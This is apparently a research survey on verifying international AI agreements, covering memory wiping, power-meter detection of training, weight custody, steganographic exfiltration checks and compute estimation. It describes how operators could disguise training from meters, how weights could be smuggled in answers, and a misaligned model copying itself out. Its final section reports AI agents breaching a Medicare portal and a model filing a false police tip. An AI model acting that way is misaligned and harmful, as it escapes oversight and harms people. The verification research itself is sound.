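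Amodo Design's engineers first tried the procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory along with an attached drive. They then measured the speed of the calculation on a server with H200 chips. From that speed, they estimated that wiping a GB200 tray, one of the units that make up a current Nvidia rack, would take 43 minutes, excluding the disks. The company had to correct its first published timings, which had left out part of the security requirement.

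Disks take far longer to wipe. The engineers filled a one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 gigabytes, and filling the whole drive took an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would need about 24 hours if it wrote to its drives one after another. The often-repeated 24-hour figure for a rack is an extrapolation from one drive, and nobody has wiped a rack in this way. Writing to several drives at once might shorten the time considerably.

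Another figure, that the wipe would leave more than 100 terabytes per rack untouched, is an outside reader's estimate and also not a test result. It adds up, over a whole rack, the spare capacity that drives reserve for their own use and hide from the operating system. Amodo Design expects less than one gigabyte to escape a wipe, once engineers have minimized the software that must stay in memory. The two figures differ mainly because only the larger one counts the hidden part of the drives. An operator could use that space only by reprogramming the drives, which a government could do.

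Both problems would largely disappear if the racks had no disks and the operator kept its storage elsewhere, a setup Amodo Design plans to study. A daily 43-minute wipe would take up about 3% of the machines' time and make a bandwidth limit more effective. At 1 megabyte a second, a rack could send out only 86 gigabytes between wipes, less than a tenth of one uncompressed set of corrections for a trillion-weight model. But reloading an approved model of that size at the same speed would take over eleven days, so the limit would need an exception. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a server the verifier trusts could check the weights before they enter the cluster at full speed.

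### Training in a site's power draw

A power meter on a data centre's supply cable does not depend on the operator's honesty or on the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses the rhythm of the power draw to detect training. During training, thousands of chips draw a lot of power while they calculate together, then less while they exchange corrections, and this cycle repeats about once a second. During inference, requests start and finish at different times, so the power varies without a steady beat.

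The beat drifts, because a slow or overheated chip holds up all the others. A test for one fixed frequency found 98% of simulated runs when the beat was steady, but only 23% when it wandered by 0.4 cycles a second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a wandering tone. It cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and calculates how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then searches for the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

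score = average over frames of (strength of the chosen frequency − penalty for moving away from the previous one)

A long training run produces a strong path that moves slowly, so it scores well. Noise may be strong in places, but a path that follows it jumps around, and the penalty for jumping lowers its score. A score above about 0.91 counts as training. This threshold gives a false alarm in 1% of five-minute recordings. In simulation, the method found at least 96% of runs when the operator did nothing to hide them. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less.

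Every power recording in the study was simulated. The training part follows a published model whose settings came from measurements of real data centres and chips, but its creators could not check it against readings from a whole site because companies keep those secret. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference part and have not checked it against recordings. Independent experiments on real chips support the general idea, though they took measurements from much closer. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second from a probe on a single chip's power cables and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. A method that used the chip's own sensors reached 98.2% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads once the operator disguised them.

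Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of hiding the beat, each at several strengths. The detector still found at least 95% of runs in 43 of the 46 settings. The most effective disguises varied the amount of work between training steps. One version hid 55% of five-minute recordings and another hid 73%. Neither slowed the chips down, but both made training less efficient. When the team trained a model with 30 million weights on one A100, the first version needed 267% more computation to learn as much, and the second needed 93% more. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, and nobody knows whether the penalty stays the same at that scale.

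Monitoring for longer helps the verifier catch disguised runs. About three of the 288 five-minute recordings in a day would raise a false alarm at an honest site, so the study combines the recordings into a single test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. That test caught every run using the first disguise within six hours. It caught 44% of runs using the second within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining 13% would have escaped however long the meter ran.

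An alarm that takes hours, like an audit the next morning, could come too late to stop a large site from passing MIRI's cap. The simulated run drew between 20% and 90% of the variable power in these tests, so it is unclear whether the meter would detect a run on 1% of a site's chips.

The method detects a rhythm in power draw, which sources other than training can also produce. Legitimate work in large regular batches might trigger it, and so might the chips' own power controls, which produced a similar signal on the A100. A battery between the chips and the meter could smooth the load and hide the rhythm, and grid operators may want one there for ordinary reasons. The verifier would then have to meter the battery itself or move the meter to the chips' side of it. Even a correct alarm reveals little about the size of the run, so the method suits an inference-only rule much better than a cap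 on training.

### How ready the checks are

| Check | Tested on real hardware | Only simulated or calculated | Main untested part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth limits | Traffic between two servers with four A100s; Amodo Design's limiter for one tray | Slowdown of a large training run | Reinforcement learning, and an operator who tampers with the monitor |
| Network taps | Early prototypes; similar commercial devices | The full design, its storage and its cost for 100,000 chips | The complete device under attack |
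| Bit-exact repetition | Inference on several kinds of Nvidia chip, and its imitation on ordinary processors | Computing the verifier needs | Training, and other makers' chips |
| Memory wiping | A Raspberry Pi, an H200 server and one drive | Times for a GB200 tray or system | A whole rack at once |
| Power readings | Probes on single chips; the cost of hiding on one A100 | All readings for a whole site | A meter at a real data centre |

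None of these experiments took place at a frontier data centre. Exact repetition of inference is closest to practical use, because Cankaya tested it on software that companies already run, and DeepSeek has adopted predictable calculations in a frontier model for its own reasons. Power analysis of a whole site is furthest from practical use, because its main result comes from simulated recordings.

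The main obstacle to the next round of tests is access to equipment and data, rather than money. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install a basic bandwidth monitor in a couple of person-weeks, and Cankaya's team expects a demonstration tap to take a few engineers a few months. Kimpson and colleagues have planned a study with many chips and an external meter but don't have the equipment, and the companies that do have it keep their power readings secret. Even without a treaty, a frontier developer could help settle several of these questions by letting outsiders put a meter and a monitor on one working cluster.

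## Studies of how weights could be guarded and accounted for

Taps, meters and repeated computations can show what a cluster did during a run. They do not show what happened to the weights afterwards. An agreement could require the prover to back up four claims about a model's weights:

- a given file is the model the prover declared;
- nobody has altered it since;
- copies exist only in the places the prover has listed;
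- the prover has deleted it.

### What a prover can and cannot prove

Cankaya lists rules that the United States and China might agree on. One would have developers send hashes of every checkpoint, and of the training data behind it, to at least one independent body. A hash is enough for that body to prove later that a file is the declared model, with almost no loss of secrecy for the developer.

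Matching hashes show conclusively that two weight files are identical, but differing hashes are only weak evidence that the models are different. Converting a model from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers changes its hash but barely changes its behaviour, so a prover could easily give a hidden copy a different hash. A verifier can therefore use hashes to identify the files it is shown, but not to search for copies.

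The chips may also be running something other than the file on the disk. The verifier can test this by regenerating a sample of answers with the declared weights, as in Cankaya's sealed room. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code. Two governments could use one to check that the model they test is the one the developer deploys. Existing AI chips may not be secure enough for this when their owner is a state.

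Recalculating a weight file's hash shows whether the file has changed. But developers fine-tune models for legitimate reasons, so a verifier will often find a new hash and need to know how the weights changed. Finding out requires a training record like those in Shavit's scheme, so a verifier can rule out forbidden changes only as reliably as it can verify training.

Inspecting a file, a machine or a building cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere. Deletion has the same problem, because wiping every declared machine can show that those machines no longer hold the weights, but not that there is no copy on a portable drive in a safe. Encryption helps a little, because a developer who stores only encrypted copies can make them all useless by destroying the key. The verifier then has to know that nobody copied the key, which is easy to copy because it is usually only 32 bytes long.

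The verifier can rule out other copies only if it knows where the weights have been since training began and that none could have been taken elsewhere. Custody therefore has to start with the first checkpoint, before any weights leave the machines that made them. For a model trained before the agreement, the verifier would have to rely on the developer's word, staff interviews and intelligence.

### Security levels for weights

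Most research on keeping weights inside a building comes from computer security, where researchers assume that the owner is honest and wants to keep thieves out. Under an agreement, the owner might secretly copy the weights. Good security would not convince a suspicious verifier that the owner has made no copies, but without it even an honest owner cannot be sure where its weights are.

In 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined five security levels according to the attackers a developer could probably stop. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise them as follows:

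| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the most capable state-level hackers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the same hackers |

Security reviews put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3, around the middle of this scale, according to a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Other developers may be further behind. Bengio and colleagues found in February that some had made no public commitment on security.

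A developer at level 3 cannot reliably keep out skilled hackers working for a government. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would be the most likely to steal the other's weights. An American company could give inspectors an honest list of every copy it knew of, but the list could still omit stolen copies.

#### Work towards protection against states

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of a standard for security level 5, published in March. It came from a task force that includes security engineers from frontier laboratories. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to prepare, up to $1 billion, and knowledge years ahead of published research.

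Under their draft, a company would train its most sensitive models and use them internally on a network with no outside connections. Every machine on that network that handles the weights would sit in a "weight enclave", which would occupy a single site and run only code that the company had tested and signed. AI models doing research would run their experiments outside the enclaves. Hardware would cap the rate at which data could leave an enclave, which would limit even a theft that nobody noticed. Staff would carry larger transfers on encrypted drives.

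Much of this would also suit a treaty verifier, because weights that exist only in a few enclaves are easier to account for. But the design makes some commercial work harder. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, and Thiergart and colleagues speculate that couriers might carry each day's updates between sites on drives.

The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. That requires work with long lead times. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the features that isolate a model's memory still rely on a separate processor, and commercial chipmakers do not try to defend against physical attack. Companies may also be unable to vet staff thoroughly enough without government help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists hardware-enforced protection of weights as a goal and ranks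 defence against the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. They expect the defences against states to cover much of this threat, but they left measures aimed specifically at such a model for later versions, which is a notable gap for loss of control.

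### How far a limit on outgoing data protects a model

The time needed to send a model out through a limited link is

time = size of the weights ÷ outgoing rate

Transferring a one-terabyte model takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second and about 250 years at one kilobit a second. Cankaya hopes to keep hidden signals below the slower rate.

Thiergart and colleagues leave the rate to each company, to set according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The difficulty is that customers' answers have to use the same link. At the 2,000 tokens a second that Cankaya's team assumed, an H100 produces about 4 kilobytes of text a second, so each limit leaves room for only so many chips:

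| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte | H100s whose text would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 400 megabytes a second | 42 minutes | 100,000 |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 2,500 |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 250 |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 25 |
| 1 kilobit a second | 250 years | Fewer than one |

A site with 100,000 chips serving the public therefore needs a network link that could carry the model out in under an hour. Even the thirteen chips that hold a single copy of a trillion-weight model, running at full speed, would send out as much text, by data size, as the model itself in about seven months. A hard cap on outgoing data protects weights well in an enclave used for internal research, where little has to leave, but it cannot by itself protect a busy commercial service. Operators can reduce the traffic, for example by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning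 before sending an answer, but Thiergart and colleagues accept that the cap works only while the model is much larger than the output people need from it.

The cap also has to apply to all copies combined. If ten sites each hold the same model and may each send 10 megabytes a second, a thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth from each and have the whole model in under three hours.

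The acceptable rate of leakage depends on how long the weights stay valuable. Rinberg and colleagues point out that if a leak takes months or years, the thief may end up with a model that is no longer worth having. Slowing leaks to that rate is a reasonable standard for a company whose competitors keep releasing better models. Under a halt, nobody would be training better models, so a guarded model would stay valuable and dangerous for much longer, and an agreement would need stricter limits than a company would choose for itself.

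### Checking answers for smuggled weights

Rinberg and colleagues studied a commercial service that sends out too much data for a cap on outgoing traffic to protect the model's weights. They assume that an attacker has taken over the servers that run the model and can reach an accomplice only through the answers sent to customers. The attacker could hide parts of the weights in those answers, a technique called steganography. The researchers wanted to limit how much of the model an attacker could send out this way without being caught.

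They define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker receives a random string of n bits, which stands for the weights, and the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices.
2. The attacker writes a response for the accomplice.
3. A "warden" that knows the seed inspects the response. If the warden flags it, the attacker loses.
4. Otherwise the accomplice tries to reconstruct the string, and the attacker wins only if every bit is right.

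An attacker who guesses wins with probability 2^−n. A warden's policy counts as secure if it seldom flags honest responses and no attacker can do much better than guessing.

The defence relies on being able to reproduce a model's choice of tokens. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one using numbers generated from a seed. Given the same model, prompt and seed, an uncompromised server should pick the same token again. The service therefore logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate server with a trusted copy of the model rechecks a random sample of the answers. Checking takes less computing time than producing the answers, because the model can process a finished text in one pass instead of writing it token by token.

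Rounding differences prevent a perfect match. In the experiments, rounding could change which token was chosen in about 2% of positions. The checking server therefore estimates how likely an honest run would be to produce each token and checks how highly the model ranked that token. It treats tokens that fail both tests as dangerous.

This makes the attacker's freedom measurable. If the server would accept any of k tokens at a position, the attacker can convey at most log2(k) bits there, which is zero bits for one acceptable token and one bit for two. Adding up the positions gives an upper limit on the leak, regardless of how the attacker hides the data.

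Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the information in the traffic could still carry a hidden message, and fewer than 1% of legitimate tokens caused a false alarm. Stealing the weights would therefore take an attacker more than 200 times as long. For a one-terabyte model at a service that sends out a terabyte a day, that means over 200 days instead of about one.

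As in other sampled checks, the server needs to read only a small fraction of messages. If 1% of the service's 500 million daily messages carried hidden data, a random sample of 0.02% would contain about 1,000 such messages.

The 200 days depend on the volume of traffic. At the same leak rate per byte of text, a site with 100,000 chips sending 400 megabytes of text a second would leak the model in about six days. Both times are minimums, and Rinberg and colleagues expect a real attacker to take considerably longer. Repeating inference exactly, which Cankaya has shown is possible for much ordinary inference, would remove most of the remaining room for leaks.

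Two of the method's assumptions matter more for a treaty than for a company. The first is that the checking server, the logs and the choice of samples can be trusted. A company defending itself can run the server, but a verifier who suspects the company would have to put it in something like the sealed room. The second is that the attacker has no other way to get the weights out, such as a stolen drive or a hidden radio signal.

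A third limit, directly relevant to loss of control, is that the check would miss a model that wrote its own weights into its answers. The check detects servers that depart from what the model would have written, and here the trusted copy would write the same thing. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. A model can do this only if it can read its own weights, so a developer would have to keep the weight files out of reach of any agent it runs.

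### Weights that no single party holds

Another way to prevent theft is to ensure that nobody ever has a complete copy of the weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for volunteers who train a model together over the internet and want to earn money from it. Each participant's computer holds a few consecutive layers of the network and passes its results to the next computer. A dishonest participant could still collect every layer by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names.

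To stop this, the system keeps changing the pieces so that only pieces from the same moment fit together. Suppose one participant holds the number 3, the next holds 5, and the model needs only their product, 15. If the first doubles its number and the second halves its own, they hold 6 and 2.5, and the product is still 15. Someone who combines today's 6 with yesterday's 5 gets 30. In the real system the numbers are large matrices. One neighbour multiplies its weights V by a random matrix T, the other multiplies its weights U by the inverse of T, and because

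(V T)(T⁻¹ U) = V U

the model as a whole does not change. Both neighbours then discard T.

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to two open models, with about half a billion and one billion weights, and found almost no effect on their output. They estimate that making a change every 30 seconds would slow inference by about 3% and require 10% more chip memory. They then combined mismatched layers, as a thief would have to. The resulting model performed no better than an untrained network, and repairing it by further training took at least 60% of the computation needed to train the model from scratch.

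If the 60% figure held for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a thief with every piece would still need 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a week on 1,000 H100s. The thief would then have to carry out a forbidden training run, which the verifier could look for. But nobody knows whether the figure holds for a model a thousand times larger, and the tests were simulations on one machine.

#### Joint custody by rival states

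Two governments could use the same principle to hold a dangerous model jointly, with each keeping half of the layers. Neither could run the model without the other, and either could stop it by switching off its half. This would also help guard against loss of control, because a model that tried to copy itself could get only half of its weights from either site.

Two governments could not simply adopt the system designed for volunteers. Its security assumes that most participants are honest and that any attacker controls a small share of the machines, whereas each government would control half. They would have to split the model between them from the first training step, because a government that had trained it alone would have had the whole file. The halves would have to exchange intermediate results for every training step and every answer, over a link that both governments monitored. Each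 government might use those results to train a replacement for the missing half. The 60% figure does not apply here because it measures the repair of a full set of mismatched pieces, and rebuilding half a model might take more computation or less.

Long and colleagues also concede that their system prevents anyone from inspecting the weights. Researchers often need to look inside a model to find out why it behaves badly, so two governments that split a model for safety would make some safety research harder.

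A simpler form of joint custody would keep the whole model in one data centre that both governments guard, and require both to approve before anyone copies or changes the weights. Thiergart and colleagues already want two people to authorise critical operations inside one company, but under joint custody the two would answer to rival governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists mutually trusted data centres and the protection of weights against theft among the projects that must start early because they take years.

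### Weights that developers have published

Custody measures do not work for weights that anyone can download. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still restrict some things around such models after the developer has lost control of them, but only at the right points in the supply chain. MIRI's draft takes a similar approach by capping further training.

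The objection is decisive for models that are already public, but custody can still be useful for the rest, since Bengio and colleagues report that unpublished models are on average more capable. The objection does show that custody needs a rule on publication, because guarding a dangerous model in one country would achieve little if a company elsewhere released an equally capable one. A breach of that rule would be easy to notice, but nobody could undo it.

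That rule would be hard to negotiate. In July, when some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main worry is that an authoritarian government might build models more powerful than America's, which it could do without publishing anything. Custody and inspection are relevant to that danger, unlike a ban on downloads.

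### Inspectors as a route for theft

Every person and device that an agreement brings into a data centre could leak model weights. Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the verifier is a rival government working with its own companies to steal the prover's weights, code and data. Such a verifier could send hidden signals from its monitoring equipment and could also recruit the inspectors and guards. Cankaya proposes mixing people of different backgrounds in each team so that they watch one another.

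This kind of monitoring also conflicts with the level 5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues would forbid any connection from the protected network to the outside, but a verifier's tap needs a fibre to send its hashes out. They would let only a company's most thoroughly vetted staff enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and no foreign inspector would pass that vetting. They would also have companies screen suppliers to keep out tampered hardware, which is hard to reconcile with accepting a device built by a rival state. Cankaya wants the monitoring to be at least as secure as the data centre around it. Nobody has tested whether one building can meet both sets of requirements.

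The conflict between guarding weights and accounting for them is worse for some claims than for others. The prover can send a hash of each checkpoint without letting anybody in. A hard limit on outgoing data slows thieves and also reassures the verifier that no large copy has left, though someone from each side would have to inspect the device that enforces it. Tests of what a model can do, and searches for undeclared copies, require much closer access. The riskiest power is the one in MIRI's draft to demand checkpoints, because handing them over creates extra copies.

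Inspectors add more to the risk of weight theft at sites that are already more secure. At level 3, a determined government has other ways to get the weights, so a few escorted visitors make little difference, but at level 5 they could be the easiest way in. A laboratory that had spent years and a lot of money closing every other route would have good reason to resist inspections, even if it had nothing to hide.

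## What the record of real models and incidents shows

Nobody has inspected a frontier data centre under an agreement. Outsiders learn about training runs and weights from what developers publish, what employees tell journalists, and what researchers can work out from both. Governments without inspectors would learn about a rival's models in the same ways.

### How outsiders estimate the size of a run

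Besides tracking data centres, Epoch AI keeps a public database of training compute that Epoch AI puts at more than 3,500 models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the numbers come from. If a developer publishes the total FLOP, the researchers enter that. If it publishes only the number of weights and the amount of training text, they count the operations. Each weight takes part in about two operations for every token the model reads, and the correction that follows needs about four more, so

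total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation uses only the weights that process each token.

When a developer reveals only its hardware use, the researchers calculate total computation from the number of chips, their peak speed and the duration of the run, assuming that a large run reaches about 30% to 50% of peak speed. OpenAI reported that its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. At 30% of peak speed, that is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

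When the developer gives none of this, the researchers can plot benchmark scores against training compute for models with known totals and read off the compute that matches the new model's scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose totals it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which was trained with 1.0 × 10^24. A government relying on that estimate would have concluded that DeepSeek had far exceeded MIRI's cap, when it had only just reached it. The researchers do not apply the method to reasoning models, which use extra computation when they answer and may score higher for the same training compute.

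By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP. It rated nine of the compute estimates as high-precision, fourteen as low-precision and ten as speculative, and it gave no figure for eight of the speculative ones. Another 22 models might have passed the threshold. The entries below show how much the estimates depend on what developers chose to reveal.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Basis of the estimate | Epoch AI's rating |
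|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | The developer's announcement | High-precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Weights and training text | High-precision |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Second-hand reports of chips and duration | Low-precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Company comments that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars | Low-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Its presumed scale relative to earlier models | Speculative |
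| o3 | None | Its presumed base model and OpenAI's resources | Speculative |

According to Epoch AI, a speculative estimate of a model's training compute may be 31 times too high or too low. That range spans a factor of nearly 1,000, while the thresholds for reporting and banning runs in MIRI's draft agreement are only a factor of 100 apart. Even an estimate accurate to within a factor of three would establish only clear violations. A developer trying to avoid detection could also make the estimate less accurate by publishing less.

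Post-training is even harder to see in the data. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a post-trained version of V3, and it calls such variants difficult to track. The database would therefore be of limited use for enforcing a cap on post-training.

### What is known about the models of 2026

Public estimates have fallen behind the newest models. Epoch AI's summary of findings lists Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which analyzes Anthropic's Mythos Preview, reports finding no reliable compute estimates for recent models. It quotes a guess by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, based on Anthropic's overall computing supply, that Mythos Preview took about 10^27 FLOP.

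In early December, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, gave a much lower figure for the company's models in general. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less. The pseudonymous forum user backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this total includes post-training. Both figures can be right if Mythos is one of the exceptions, as a reply to that post suggested.

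The size of Anthropic's fleet cannot settle the question. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million. By the formula used earlier for breakout times, a tenth of those chips could do 10^27 FLOP in about 97 days, and a hundredth could do 10^26 in the same time, so Anthropic had more than enough chips for either run. The fleet estimates are uncertain because OpenAI is the only one of the five developers studied that has disclosed its capacity over time.

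Trends are also a poor guide to a particular model's training compute. OpenAI had usually increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number GPT generation, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5. In May 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated from past growth and projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. If McCandlish is right, one of the leading developers has added fewer models to that count than one would expect from its products.

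The lower figure is more troubling for verification. A four-month run of 10^26 FLOP needs a cluster only about as large as the smallest that intelligence services can probably find. A run that took "considerably less", in the company's words, could use a smaller one. BackslashN points out that Plan A would let algorithmic research be public because it assumes that every cluster large enough to exploit that research would be monitored.

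Outsiders cannot check McCandlish's statement, and the usual practice is to accept such statements. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects predictions on policy questions, has asked whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. It will settle the question using developers' statements, and will use Epoch AI's estimates only if there are none. That rule is sensible for a forecasting contest, but in an agreement it would let the prover decide whether it had complied.

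### The computing outside the final run

A developer's announced model is the result of the last step in a long process. Before it, the company runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic training data, tests ideas and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of final runs with total research and development spending on computing at three companies:

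| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending rather than FLOP. Experiments use chips less fully than a final run does, so the final run's share of computation is probably higher. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%.

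Denain and Wu could make this comparison only because the spending figures happened to become public. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. OpenAI's 2024 totals came from reports in The Information and The New York Times, according to Epoch AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered a regular alternative, a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing. Anthropic intends to have outside evaluators monitor such figures, but until they do, the snapshot is the company's own account.

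Final training runs use only a small share of a developer's research computing. A verifier who knew the exact size of every announced run would therefore still have to account for most of that computing, and a forbidden run could be hidden among the experiments. Secrecy about the final run also gives limited protection, because Denain and Wu argue that a competitor who learns which ideas work could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

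### Models that companies have not released

Epoch AI's researchers look for large models among recent releases, at the top of leaderboards and among the most downloaded files. Their database therefore leaves out any model that its developer never reveals. In 2025, Epoch AI thought this gap mainly affected small models, because the largest ones were likely to become publicly known.

That assumption now looks doubtful. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in Axios on 24 November that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests and that staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anonymous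 employees may exaggerate, and the report does not measure how much more powerful the unreleased models are. But an unreleased Claude model had produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open for more than 150 years, and unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack.

Within two weeks, the companies had confirmed part of the story. On 22 November, Pachocki of OpenAI published the company's pre-training loss from GPT-3.5 onwards. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pre-training, so a lower loss means a better model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the equivalent curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to 机器之心, OpenAI's curve includes an unreleased model from November, and Anthropic's ends with three internal models from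 August, September and November. The last of these scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on a combined measure of capability.

People outside Anthropic therefore waited up to four months for official confirmation that the August model existed, and they still do not know how much compute it took or how many copies there are. Pachocki published the curves to support a proposal that laboratories set common limits partly based on loss, and pause at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is an incomplete basis for an agreement because it does not change with reinforcement learning, and outsiders cannot measure the loss of a model that its developer keeps to itself.

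If companies do stop releasing their best models, outsiders will lose the product announcements from which they have learned about most training runs. These announcements give the approximate date of a run, benchmark scores and often a price. A developer can still use a model it keeps internal for research on the next one, which is the use that advocates of pacing worry about most.

### Copies of weights and of abilities

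Confirmed leaks of weights have become public quickly because the people who leaked them wanted others to have them. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, The Verge reported. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b, and people soon suspected that the French company Mistral had made it. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

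In both cases the weights leaked from an organisation or person the developer had deliberately given them to. A register of copies would therefore have to include those held by customers and research partners as well as those on the developer's own servers. Neither case shows how long it would take to discover a theft by a government, because a government would have no reason to post the file.

Most copies of powerful models exist because developers published the weights, not because of leaks. Scher and colleagues mention OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Llama 3.1 405B, also free to download, took nearly forty times the training compute allowed under MIRI's cap. Nobody can recall a published model, so the number of them can only grow. Outsiders also know more about these models than about others, because anyone with the file can count the weights.

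Distillation can copy a model's abilities without copying its weights. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than either DeepSeek or Moonshot, two other Chinese developers. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this, because the evidence was in Anthropic's logs. Andon Labs, which tests AI models, noticed that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu put little weight on this, because a model could pick up the habit from the large amount of AI-written text on the internet.

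By a rough estimate, such copying would have to be reported under MIRI's draft but would use less than a third of the compute the draft allows for further training of old models. If each of the 13 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, training on all of them once would mean 26 billion tokens. For a model that uses 200 billion weights per token, the formula above gives about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Guarding the original weights would not prevent this copying, so a custody system would also need to watch for customers who collect answers in bulk.

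### How companies reported their own incidents

The incidents of 2026 mostly involved the actions of AI agents, not secret training or stolen weights, but they are still useful evidence of how soon a developer tells outsiders about something embarrassing. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

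OpenAI disclosed the attacks on Hugging Face and Modal Labs between those dates, on 21 July. By then its agent had already entered the Australian system, and about two months passed before the government knew. Either OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach or it had noticed and not told the government. The difference would matter a great deal to a verifier, but an outsider could not tell from the delay which had happened. Readers of the July disclosure could not have known that it was incomplete.

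Anthropic's own review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October, found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In one July case, a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The police complained that the incident took two months to detect and report. To its credit, Anthropic volunteered the information, but for most of the summer it had either not known or not reported what its model had done.

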